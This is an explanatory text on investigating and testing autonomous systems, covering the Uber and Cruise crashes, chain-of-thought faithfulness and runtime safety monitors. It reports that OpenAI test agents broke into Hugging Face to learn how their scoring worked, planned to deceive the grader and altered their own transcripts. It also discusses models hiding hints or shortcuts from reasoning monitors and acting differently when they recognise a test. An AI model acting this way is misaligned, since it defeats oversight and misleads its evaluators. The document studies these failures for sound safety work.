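Volvo's simulation relied more on the pedestrian's behaviour. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo simulated this system in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the successful cases, slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who kept walking in a straight line at constant speed. If she had stopped when she heard the brakes, some of those successes might have been collisions.

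The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. This is compatible with the software diagnosis, because a crash can result from both a machine's decision and a person's failure to correct it.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent, with confidential parts blacked out. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from that review and a law firm's accompanying report.

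Exponent examined the car's perception, predictions and planned movements frame by frame, and checked the maintenance records. That morning the car had signalled that its right front camera needed recalibration, and technicians had cleaned the sensors and tested the calibration. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the collision.

After a collision, the car's software estimated how severe the collision was, partly from the type of object and the side of the car that was hit, and then chose how to stop. The software's mistake was misidentifying the side. The object's exact label didn't matter here, because the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible person.

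Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, according to Exponent's report, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise lists a mapping error as a contributing factor, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

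Koopman's timeline shows how little time anyone had to intervene. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again a twentieth of a second later. It reached 7.7 mph before the trapped pedestrian made a wheel spin. The software detected the wheel slip, treated it as a problem with the car's ability to move, and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact. If it had not, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Stopping was the right action, but the software still had not detected that someone was under the car.

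A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The failure therefore began in perception, after the sensors had captured the evidence. As a result, the world model was wrong about where the pedestrian was, and that error led to the decision to pull over.

Koopman argues that the decision rule was also at fault. The car had tracked a pedestrian up to a collision and then lost her, so he thinks it should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff. This seems right, because any car has blind spots close to its body, and better classification will not remove all of them. A rule requiring a person's approval would still help when the software gets the location wrong. Exponent concluded that the events were too complex to assign a single root cause.

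The two accounts also differ on whether the first impact was avoidable. Cruise says the taxi hit the pedestrian "unavoidably". Koopman, citing Exponent, says it could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent's review cites research finding that most drivers react to a clear hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds, so a person who didn't react until she entered the lane would probably have hit her too. However, the Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, so some drivers would have reacted earlier.

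An incomplete record misled Cruise at first. The longest video its staff had that night lasted 14 seconds and ended before the car moved again. Based on that video, they drafted a statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. An engineer found the second movement in other data at 3:45 a.m., and the full 45-second video later confirmed it. Investigators should therefore check that a clip covers the whole event before they explain it.

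Cruise recalled the software in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and Cruise described the defect as pulling over when the car should have stayed still. Exponent's published review leaves out many details of how the software classified the impact, so outsiders cannot reproduce the classification.

### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

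In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two staff members from the independent evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

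They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. To estimate how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the dataset contained slightly over 90% of that activity.

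From these records, the investigators could establish in some detail what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

The agents' motive was less obvious. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and many of the agents had such tasks. They soon worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. But they thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

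This conclusion depends partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove them, but their conduct also supports it. They could already produce the answers, and most of their messages before the attack were about deceiving the scoring program.

The agents were trying to get round a check that did not exist in OpenAI's scoring. This mistaken belief explains much of their effort, but it does not fully explain the attack, because their written reasoning shows they knew it was outside their assigned task. Telling them how the scoring worked might have removed their reason for this attack without changing their willingness to break rules for another reason.

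Some of the evidence may be false, because agents had altered records in at least 96 transcripts. The alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but a more successful one might have left no trace. Vehicle testers also worry about gaps and clock errors, but they don't usually have to deal with a system altering its own log. The investigators also lacked exact times for individual actions, so they reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 known times.

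There were also too many transcripts for the investigators to read them all, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. It overlooked data, invented differences between sets of transcripts, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, it failed to make clear that one agent's actions were malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Their counts and summaries are therefore less certain than a timeline that people could check line by line.

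The investigators also could not use replay, because the other 95% or so of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They could not, for instance, give the model the same messages with a correct description of the scoring and see whether it still joined the attack. They could compare what different agents had done, but those agents also differed in their tasks, their starting times and the messages they had read.

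They also did not trace the behaviour to training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded this. One researcher noted that some of the agents' training had encouraged them to collaborate, which could explain why they followed requests from other agents. To test this, investigators would need to examine the training data and compare models trained with and without it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already called for investigations of serious incidents to cover how an agent's training and conditions of use gave rise to its motives.

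## Do the recorded reasons show how the system really decides?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack worked out the agents' motive partly from what the agents wrote while planning it. They used this evidence cautiously, because a system can record a reason that had nothing to do with its decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated or recorded reason actually caused the decision.

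A complete record can still misrepresent how the system decided. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign. The car's written explanation is "no obstacles ahead". Engineers who trust this explanation will look for a fault in detection, when the fault was in classification.

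### Which recorded reasons are causes?

When the truck stopped at the dense bush, its planner had scored stopping at 0.86 and steering right at 0.31, and the selection code took the higher score. If the two scores had been swapped, the truck would have steered right. The logged scores therefore caused the choice, provided they are the numbers the code compared. A logging program that recalculates the scores a moment later, from a newer world model, could store numbers that had no effect on the choice. Testers can rule this out by reading the code.

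The scores explain only the last step, not why the network produced the "boulder" label. To explain a network's output, testers usually need a separate process, which might highlight the influential parts of the image, describe the network's internal signals in words, or write an explanation. The result may match the real cause, but nothing in the software guarantees this.

An explanation that a language model writes after acting cannot have caused the action. Reasoning that it writes beforehand, often called its chain of thought, can affect the answer, because the model uses that text when producing the answer. But the model may also reach the answer in another way and write reasoning that happens to fit.

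### Changing the supposed cause

To test a recorded reason, testers change the supposed cause, hold the rest fixed and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the truck carries a language model that writes a sentence about each decision. After one stop it writes "stopped because the bush blocks the view". The bush does block the view, so the sentence looks right. The team then simulates the approach 100 times with each of these edits to the world model:

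| Edit | Stops in 100 approaches |
|---|---|
| None | 95 |
| Mark the area behind the bush as visible | 93 |
| Delete a person the truck passed a minute earlier | 8 |
| Make both edits | 6 |

Clearing the view makes no difference beyond chance, so the sentence does not give the cause. The truck stopped because its world model still contained a person it had already passed. If a team believed the sentence, it would expect the truck to stop at the next dense bush, but the truck would probably drive on. If each edit had instead cut the number of stops to about 50, both facts would have contributed, and the sentence would have been true but incomplete.

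Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed can be difficult. In a modular system, the team can edit one entry and leave the others alone. But if the team thinned out the branches of a bush on a real track, the bush's colour and outline would change too, and the network might label it differently.

A recorded reason can be true even if removing it doesn't change the decision. In the replays of the dense bush, the boulder label and the blocked view were each enough to stop the truck, so it still stopped when only one was removed. Language models can also have more than one way to reach an answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. A changed decision can also be misleading, because deleting a step may leave a text unlike anything the model would write, and the model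 may respond to that strangeness rather than to the missing step.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for faithful reasoning. Each step must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must include every important cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They call all four jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. Testers do better without the soundness condition, because if the truck wrongly infers that it cannot drive over a bush, a faithful record has to contain that mistake.

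### Highlighted images

Researchers learned from early tools for explaining image classifiers that a convincing explanation can have little to do with the network. Many of these tools calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change a label's score, then highlight the pixels with the largest effect in a salience map. A map that highlights a bush's outline can suggest that the network recognised the bush by its shape even if it did not.

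Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One compares a trained network's map with the map for the same design filled with random numbers. The other compares it with the map for a network trained on shuffled labels, which cannot have learned what the objects look like. If the maps hardly differ, they cannot show what the trained network learned. Some maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws outlines and contains no classifier.

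Only two of the tested methods fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods whose maps did not depend on what the network had learned. In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the plain pixel-effect map for a picture of a bird changed greatly as researchers randomised the network layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A method that multiplies each pixel's effect by its brightness kept the bird's outline throughout, because multiplying by the image puts the image back into the map.

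The checks also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated them with pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain map both passed on this task. The paper still rejects maps that do not depend on the network, but concludes that passing may be too weak a requirement to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

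A map that passes can still highlight pixels that made no difference to the decision, but testers can use it to choose what to change first. In the truck's case, a map might have highlighted the grey dead branches, but the team learned that the branches mattered by colouring them green and running the network again.

### Changing signals inside a network

Researchers can also apply the test to a network's internal values. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy some internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, a team could copy values from a run with green branches into a run with grey ones. If the label changes from "boulder" to "vegetation", those values carry information that affects the label.

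Work of this kind has exposed false explanations. Barez and colleagues describe an analysis by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined features that calculate with features that work like a lookup table for sums such as "something near 36 plus something near 60". When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another case, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal signals indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

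These findings concern particular prompts, so they do not show how much of a model's behaviour such methods can explain. Barez and colleagues list several obstacles to wider use. A network spreads its calculations over many components, and changing one may disturb others. The most detailed methods become very laborious on large models, while less demanding ones mostly find correlations. Some researchers train networks with far fewer connections, which are easier to trace, but these networks must be much larger to perform as well as ordinary ones.

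### Internal signals put into words

In May 2026 Anthropic presented a way to turn a model's internal signals into sentences. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, one model describes a set of signals in words, and another tries to reconstruct the signals from the description. Anthropic trains the two models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

The descriptions contained things that the model's written reasoning did not. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It could have used this for blackmail but refused, giving ethical reasons, while the description of its internal signals included the phrase "safety evaluation context". Signs that the model recognised a test appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of the evaluations its written reasoning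 hardly ever mentioned being tested. Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026) reports such signs in 16% of cases in tests of behaviour and 26% in programming tests, against less than 1% in writing.

Infobae concludes that the model adjusts its behaviour when it suspects a test. The descriptions alone do not establish this, because a network can represent a fact that does not affect its decision. The training also rewards descriptions that help to rebuild the signals, which does not guarantee that every detail is true. To find out whether the suspicion matters, researchers have to add or remove it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research did this with written reasoning. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when they added them.

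The descriptions can still be valuable leads. Infobae reports that an early version of one model sometimes answered in Russian when people wrote in English. The description suggested that the model had inferred from clues as slight as the word "vodka" that the user was a Russian speaker. Researchers then found training examples that paired questions translated into English with answers in the original language. These examples supported the explanation independently of the description.

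In another of Infobae's examples, researchers rigged a calculator to return a wrong result. The model had already worked out the right answer internally, and it gave that answer without mentioning that the calculator's result was different. Testers who read only the log would see a correct answer after a call to a calculator, and might wrongly conclude that the answer came from the calculator.

### The hint experiments

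Researchers can supply a cause for a model's answer and measure how often its written reasoning leaves that cause out. Anthropic did this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the design. A model answers a question, then answers it again with a hint in the prompt. If its answer changes to the one in the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

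The six types of hint in the prompts included suggestions from the user and data about the question that revealed the answer. On average, the hints appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of the cases where it used them, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length and detail are not evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

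Anthropic also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. They often invented arguments for the wrong answer instead, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. The rates varied widely, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than size did. The table also includes an experiment by Chua and Evans, which Barez and colleagues cite.

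| Model | Mentioned the hint | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | Chua and Evans |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Anthropic |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | Chua and Evans |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | Young, lowest of 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | Young, highest of 12 |

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice with very different results, so these rates are not fixed properties of the models. Part of the difference may come from how researchers decide what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

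Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the type of hint. Cornish and Rogers, cited by Young, found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A team that wants to know whether its agent would disclose a particular influence, such as a note in its memory, should therefore plant that kind of influence in its own tests.

Using a keyword search, Young also found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Testers who save only the answers will lose most of these acknowledgements. They should also ask whether they are getting the original reasoning, because OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests showing users a version that a separate model has summarised or cleaned up.

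### Unfaithful or incomplete?

A model's reasoning may omit a hint and still affect its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. In their experiments with three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful, but other tests gave different results. For example, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases the hint test had classified as unfaithful in many settings, and in up to 60% in one setting.

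They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the reasoning. To do this, they took reasoning that the model had written with the hint and combined it with the question without the hint, and the other way round. These invented figures show how the calculation works:

| Question | Reasoning supplied | Chance of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
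| With the hint | Written without the hint | 30% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint | 55% |
| With the hint | Written with the hint | 80% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises the chance by 20 percentage points, which is the direct effect. Changing only the reasoning raises it by 45 points, which is the indirect effect. Making both changes raises it by 70 points, 5 more than the sum, because each change strengthens the other's effect. In this example, most of the hint's effect comes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the hint.

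Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all three small models on every task when the hint was a professor's opinion. When the prompt contained the answer as data, the direct effect was usually larger, as one would expect if the model copied the answer and wrote a justification for it.

Sampling more often also produced more mentions of the professor's hint. One model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For the other kinds of hint, extra attempts hardly increased mentions by these small models. Only 36% of the mentions reported by the detection program were real, so the researchers repeated the tests that alter or remove reasoning, this time using cases that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

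Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omitted hint does not make the rest of the reasoning worthless. But for a tester who has one log of one decision, an incomplete account can be as misleading as a false one. If the account leaves out the professor's opinion, the tester will not predict that the answer changes when that opinion changes.

### Reading the reasoning to catch misconduct

Reasoning that reveals cheating is enough for a supervisor who wants to stop it, even if that reasoning does not fully explain the agent's decisions. OpenAI found in 2025 that a second model could catch cheating in programming tasks by reading the first model's reasoning, which often included the plan in plain words, such as "Let's hack".

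*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) states that, for this kind of monitoring to work, the incriminating part of the reasoning must appear in readable text whenever a harmful action requires reasoning. The paper proposes measuring whether a person can follow the text and whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the result. It treats both measures as separate from faithfulness.

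The benefit of the reasoning also depends on what a reader could have guessed without it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares an ideal reader who sees the reasoning with one who sees only the prompt. If the reader with only the prompt is right 90% of the time and the reader with the reasoning is right 92% of the time, the reasoning adds only 2 percentage points.

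Reading the recorded reasoning can make a monitor worse. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. When it also received the full reasoning, it missed 51%, Exame reports. OpenAI's technical report on the model does not explain the increase or give the number of records. The institute warns that models from one family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily allowed it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. Exame also mentions other experiments in which reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

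To guard against this, a team can have one monitor judge only the actions and another read the reasoning, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. The reasoning then cannot stop the first monitor from raising an alarm, but the team will have more false alarms to check.

Some models may also be able to shape their reasoning to get past a monitor. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes tests in which researchers told models, for example, to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in their reasoning. Success rates ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and most models stayed below 10%. GPT-5.4 Thinking managed 0.3% on reasoning 10,000 characters long. These mostly low rates suggest that the tested models would struggle to disguise their reasoning deliberately, but a model can leave out a hint without that skill.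 The result also doesn't hold for every developer's models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any other current model.

### Training that makes reasoning less informative

Training can teach a model to stop writing about its shortcuts while it keeps taking them. Cheng quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in which Google analysed an existing training run that had put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

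The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of such shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about them became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so a supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

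Google compared this with a similar run in which it hid the reasoning, removing the direct pressure. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall. One small run is not enough to tell how large the effect would be in another model, but OpenAI had found a similar pattern in 2025. When it penalised models for writing about cheating, most of the cheating continued and the models stopped revealing their intentions.

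Both companies advise against this kind of training. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Testers should ask a developer whether any penalty or reward in training depended on the model's reasoning, because a clean log is much weaker evidence if one did.

### How far can testers rely on written reasoning?

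OpenAI thinks monitoring written reasoning may be one of the few ways to supervise systems more capable than people. The case for it is strongest when a model cannot do a task without writing out the steps. For example, planning an attack on another company's servers takes many steps, and an agent that leaves them out of its reasoning may fail. thezvi's reading of Google's report, which supports this, is that Gemini 4 Argon can often defeat a monitor when it has a reason to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

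Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning is useful for monitoring and communication, but argue that it is not enough on its own to explain a decision. They are concerned that researchers already rely on it too much. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique and found that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Of the 37 papers on autonomous robots, 14 did so.

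The two positions are compatible because they concern different uses and tasks. A model can choose between stopping and driving on without writing anything, so a paragraph about that choice may play no part in it. A team can test whether a task requires written reasoning by having the agent do it without any. If the agent completes 80% of its tasks with written reasoning and 5% without, it needs the reasoning. If it still completes 78% without, the reasoning may contribute little to its success. Even when the agent needs the reasoning, the text may leave out why it chose one workable plan over another.

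A statement in a model's recorded reasons is also better evidence than an omission. If an agent writes that it will deceive the scoring program and then does so, testers have good grounds to believe the deception was deliberate. But if it doesn't mention deception, they have little reason to conclude that it had no such plan, given the results of the hint experiments and Google's training run.

### What each kind of record supports

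| Record | What a tester may conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that the selection code compared | These numbers decided the choice | The information behind the scores |
| Highlighted part of an image | This is a good place to start making changes | The map may follow outlines in the image and not the network's reasons |
| Internal signal that changed the decision when researchers altered it | The signal affects the decision in the cases tried | The change may have disturbed something else, and other cases may work differently |
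| Internal signal that a second model put into words | The network probably held this information | The information may not have affected the decision, or the wording may be inaccurate |
| Reasoning written before the action, for a task that needs it | The main steps probably appear in the text | An important influence may be missing, especially if training penalised the reasoning |
| Reasoning written before the action, for a task that does not need it | The stated reason is worth testing | The model may have decided by another route |
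| Explanation written after the action | The stated reason is worth testing | The text cannot have caused the action |

The same distinctions affect how a team scores its predictions. The team can count the truck's "boulder" label as a wrong reason straight away, because the later modules acted on it. If a language-model agent writes down the reason the team predicted, the team should record that the statement matched, but count the reason as confirmed only after changing the supposed cause and seeing the decision change.

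## How can a live test go ahead when the prediction may be wrong?

Testers often don't discover that their decision model is wrong until a live run, so the run has to be safe even if the truck does something they did not predict. Suppose the dense bush hides a washed-out stretch of track that would wreck the truck. Even if the testers predict a 95% chance that the truck stops, they have to plan for the 5% chance that it keeps going.

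### Limits that hold for any decision

The team can set limits without knowing what the truck will decide. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) planned a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with a crewed one. They asked which commands would be dangerous rather than trying to predict the network's choices. A system can give a command when it shouldn't, fail to give it when it should, give it too early or too late, or continue it for too long or not long enough. For example, the truck might brake hard with another vehicle close behind, or release the brakes before it has stopped. The team needs a safeguard against each of these errors, whatever its cause.

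Hobbs and colleagues also restricted the conditions. Their aircraft would fly only by day, in clear weather and between set altitudes, with no other traffic nearby except a photography aircraft at a safe distance. The other aircraft in the formation could at first be simulated, so the test aircraft could not collide with it.

For the truck, the simplest safeguard is distance. If its speed is held to 15 km/h by a limiter that the decision software cannot override, the truck travels at most 12.5 metres in three seconds and needs about 1.7 metres more to stop under hard braking. People who stay 20 metres away are therefore safe whatever the software decides, provided somebody brakes the truck within three seconds.

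The team also agrees in advance when to end a run. Its stop conditions might be:

- the truck gets so close to the washout that only hard braking will keep it out;
- a wheel leaves the marked corridor;
- a person or an unplanned vehicle enters the track;
- the truck's reported position differs from the team's measurement by more than half a metre;
- the radio link or the recorder fails for more than a second.

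The recorder is on the list because a run without a record cannot confirm a decision.

A safety operator can enforce these conditions only if there is time to react. Suppose the truck should start braking 11 metres from the bush and doesn't. An operator who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard will stop it about 2 metres short of the bush at 15 km/h. At 30 km/h, the truck will pass the bush before the operator reacts. The operator may also be looking elsewhere, as happened in the Uber crash in Tempe.

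### From predicted path to recovery

Runtime assurance covers the cases where a person would be too slow. The Department of Defense describes it as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, which can work with any algorithm that fits its interface. A monitor on the truck might repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. It measures the truck's position and speed with its own instruments.
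2. It predicts where the truck would halt if the monitor waited until the next check and then braked hard.
3. It checks whether that point is at least 1 metre short of the bush.
4. If so, it passes on the truck's own command. If not, it takes over and brakes.
5. After a takeover, it holds the brakes until the truck has stopped, then gives control to the safety operator.

The monitor predicts the path of its own emergency stop, so it doesn't need a prediction of what the truck will decide. It only has to take control while that stop is still possible. At 15 km/h, the truck travels 1.25 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes take hold and another 1.7 metres while braking at 5 m/s². With the 1-metre margin, the monitor has to take control by the time the truck is 4 metres from the bush.

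At 30 km/h, that distance grows to 10.4 metres. The team expects the truck to detect the bush at 10 to 14 metres, so the monitor would often act before the truck had decided. To see the decision, testers have to run the truck more slowly.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor for a modified F-16 fighter that takes control gradually. Its escape manoeuvre for altitude limits and forbidden areas is a level 180-degree turn. The monitor simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and finds the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the path. It also checks that the turn ends in a state the aircraft can safely maintain. It then mixes two commands:

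command flown = (1 − λ) × requested command + λ × escape command

λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

The number β sets how early the monitor starts to intervene. If β were 0.01 per foot, the escape command would have a weight of 0.7% at a margin of 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero. As the aircraft turns away from the limit, the margin grows and the pilot regains control.

In September 2024, the monitor completed all 14 of its test points in five flights, with a human pilot deliberately trying to exceed the limits. In one test, the pilot requested far more than the permitted 4 g, and the aircraft exceeded the limit by only a fraction of a g. The overshoot happened because an aircraft takes a moment to respond to a command, so testers should set the limit a little short of the real danger. The flights are good evidence that the method works on a real fighter. But an AI agent might try combinations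 of commands that the pilot didn't, and the monitor's model of the aircraft doesn't include wind.

A monitor protects only against the dangers in its list of limits. The Department of Defense considers it a significant challenge to define the safety boundary and check it in real time. The truck's monitor can use a surveyed position for the washout, but it needs a sensor to detect somebody walking onto the track. If it used the truck's own object list, any mistakes in that list would affect the monitor too. The monitor also wouldn't respond if the truck stopped for a supposed boulder, because stopping breaks no limit.

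### The decision that nobody sees

A takeover protects the truck, but it also cuts the decision short, and the team never learns what the truck would have done. How much the team loses depends on the kind of monitor. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three:

| Monitor | What it does | Effect on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Makes small changes to commands near a limit | The system keeps deciding, but in a situation that the monitor has partly created |
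| Switching | Flies or drives a set escape manoeuvre, then returns control | The record has a gap, and the system resumes from a place it did not choose |
| Latched | Keeps control until the system meets set criteria | The original decision is over |

Suppose the truck approaches the bush 100 times. It stops by itself 3 to 6 metres short in 85 runs, and the monitor takes over in the other 15. If the team leaves out the interrupted runs, the truck's success rate is 100%, but this shows only that the monitor works. A truck that stopped by itself in only 10 of 100 runs would have the same rate, because a working monitor ends every run that is heading for the washout.

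Statisticians treat interrupted runs as missing data. Leaving them out is harmless if the interruption had nothing to do with the truck's decision, such as when a thunderstorm closes the range. But if the runs most likely to fail are also the most likely to end early, leaving them out makes the failure rate look too low. Counting every takeover as a failure can make it look too high, because a nervous operator may brake when the truck was about to stop anyway.

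To judge whether its prediction was right, the team should count the 15 interrupted runs as misses. It had predicted that the truck would stop 3 to 6 metres short of the bush, but in these runs the truck was still doing 15 km/h when it was 4 metres away. To stop 3 metres short, it would have had to brake at 8.7 m/s², which a loaded truck cannot do on gravel. If the runs were independent and the forecast of 95% were right, that many misses would happen less than once in 1,000 such series.

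The truck still had room to stop before reaching the bush, so the runs do not show whether it would have. Its success rate is between 85%, if it would have stopped in none of the 15 runs, and 100%, if it would have stopped in all of them. The team should report this range, along with the number of takeovers and the reason for each.

The team can narrow the range by continuing the interrupted runs in a simulator. If the simulated truck stops in time in six of the 15 runs, the estimate becomes 91%, though it is only as reliable as the simulator. The team can also repeat the approach at a similar bush with firm ground behind it, where the monitor can let the truck finish. The truck's cameras cannot see past either bush, so the washout should not affect its decision.

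The record should also include the truck's commands after the takeover. Singletary and colleagues plot separate lines for the load the pilot requested, the load the monitor allowed and the load the aircraft experienced. If the truck commanded hard braking a tenth of a second after the takeover, it was late but would probably have stopped. Its later commands are less useful because by then it was responding to braking it had not commanded.

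### Running the software without control

The team can avoid takeovers by never giving the software control. A person drives the truck while the software receives the same sensor data and records what it would have done. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Air Force's Have Raider flight test used its automatic collision avoidance this way. The system recorded when it would have started an escape manoeuvre, while the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions.

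This method gives testers realistic situations at little risk whenever somebody drives the truck, but they have to decide which moments to examine. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that some self-driving fleets selectively save data from moments when the software and the driver disagree. That reduces the amount of data but misses any mistake that the driver and the software both make.

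Suppose a driver passes 1,000 bushes, the software disagrees at 40, and reviewers decide it was wrong at 25 of those. Its error rate is then at least 2.5%. To estimate how much higher it is, the reviewers have to check a random sample of the other 960.

The recorded choices also depend on the driver's skill. A careful driver slows down 20 metres from the bush, so the software never has to deal with a bush 8 metres ahead at full speed. Such records cannot show whether the software would have got into that position, how it would have got out, whether its braking would have been strong enough, or how other people would have reacted to it. After the software first disagrees with the driver, it is judging a situation that its own choice would have changed, as in a replay.

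### Fielding the least risky ability first

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate convincingly. In 2020, Porter and colleagues proposed that testers of such systems copy the training of doctors. A new doctor does low-risk work under supervision, and the supervisor asks what the doctor would do in more serious cases. As the answers and the work prove sound, the doctor gets harder tasks and less supervision.

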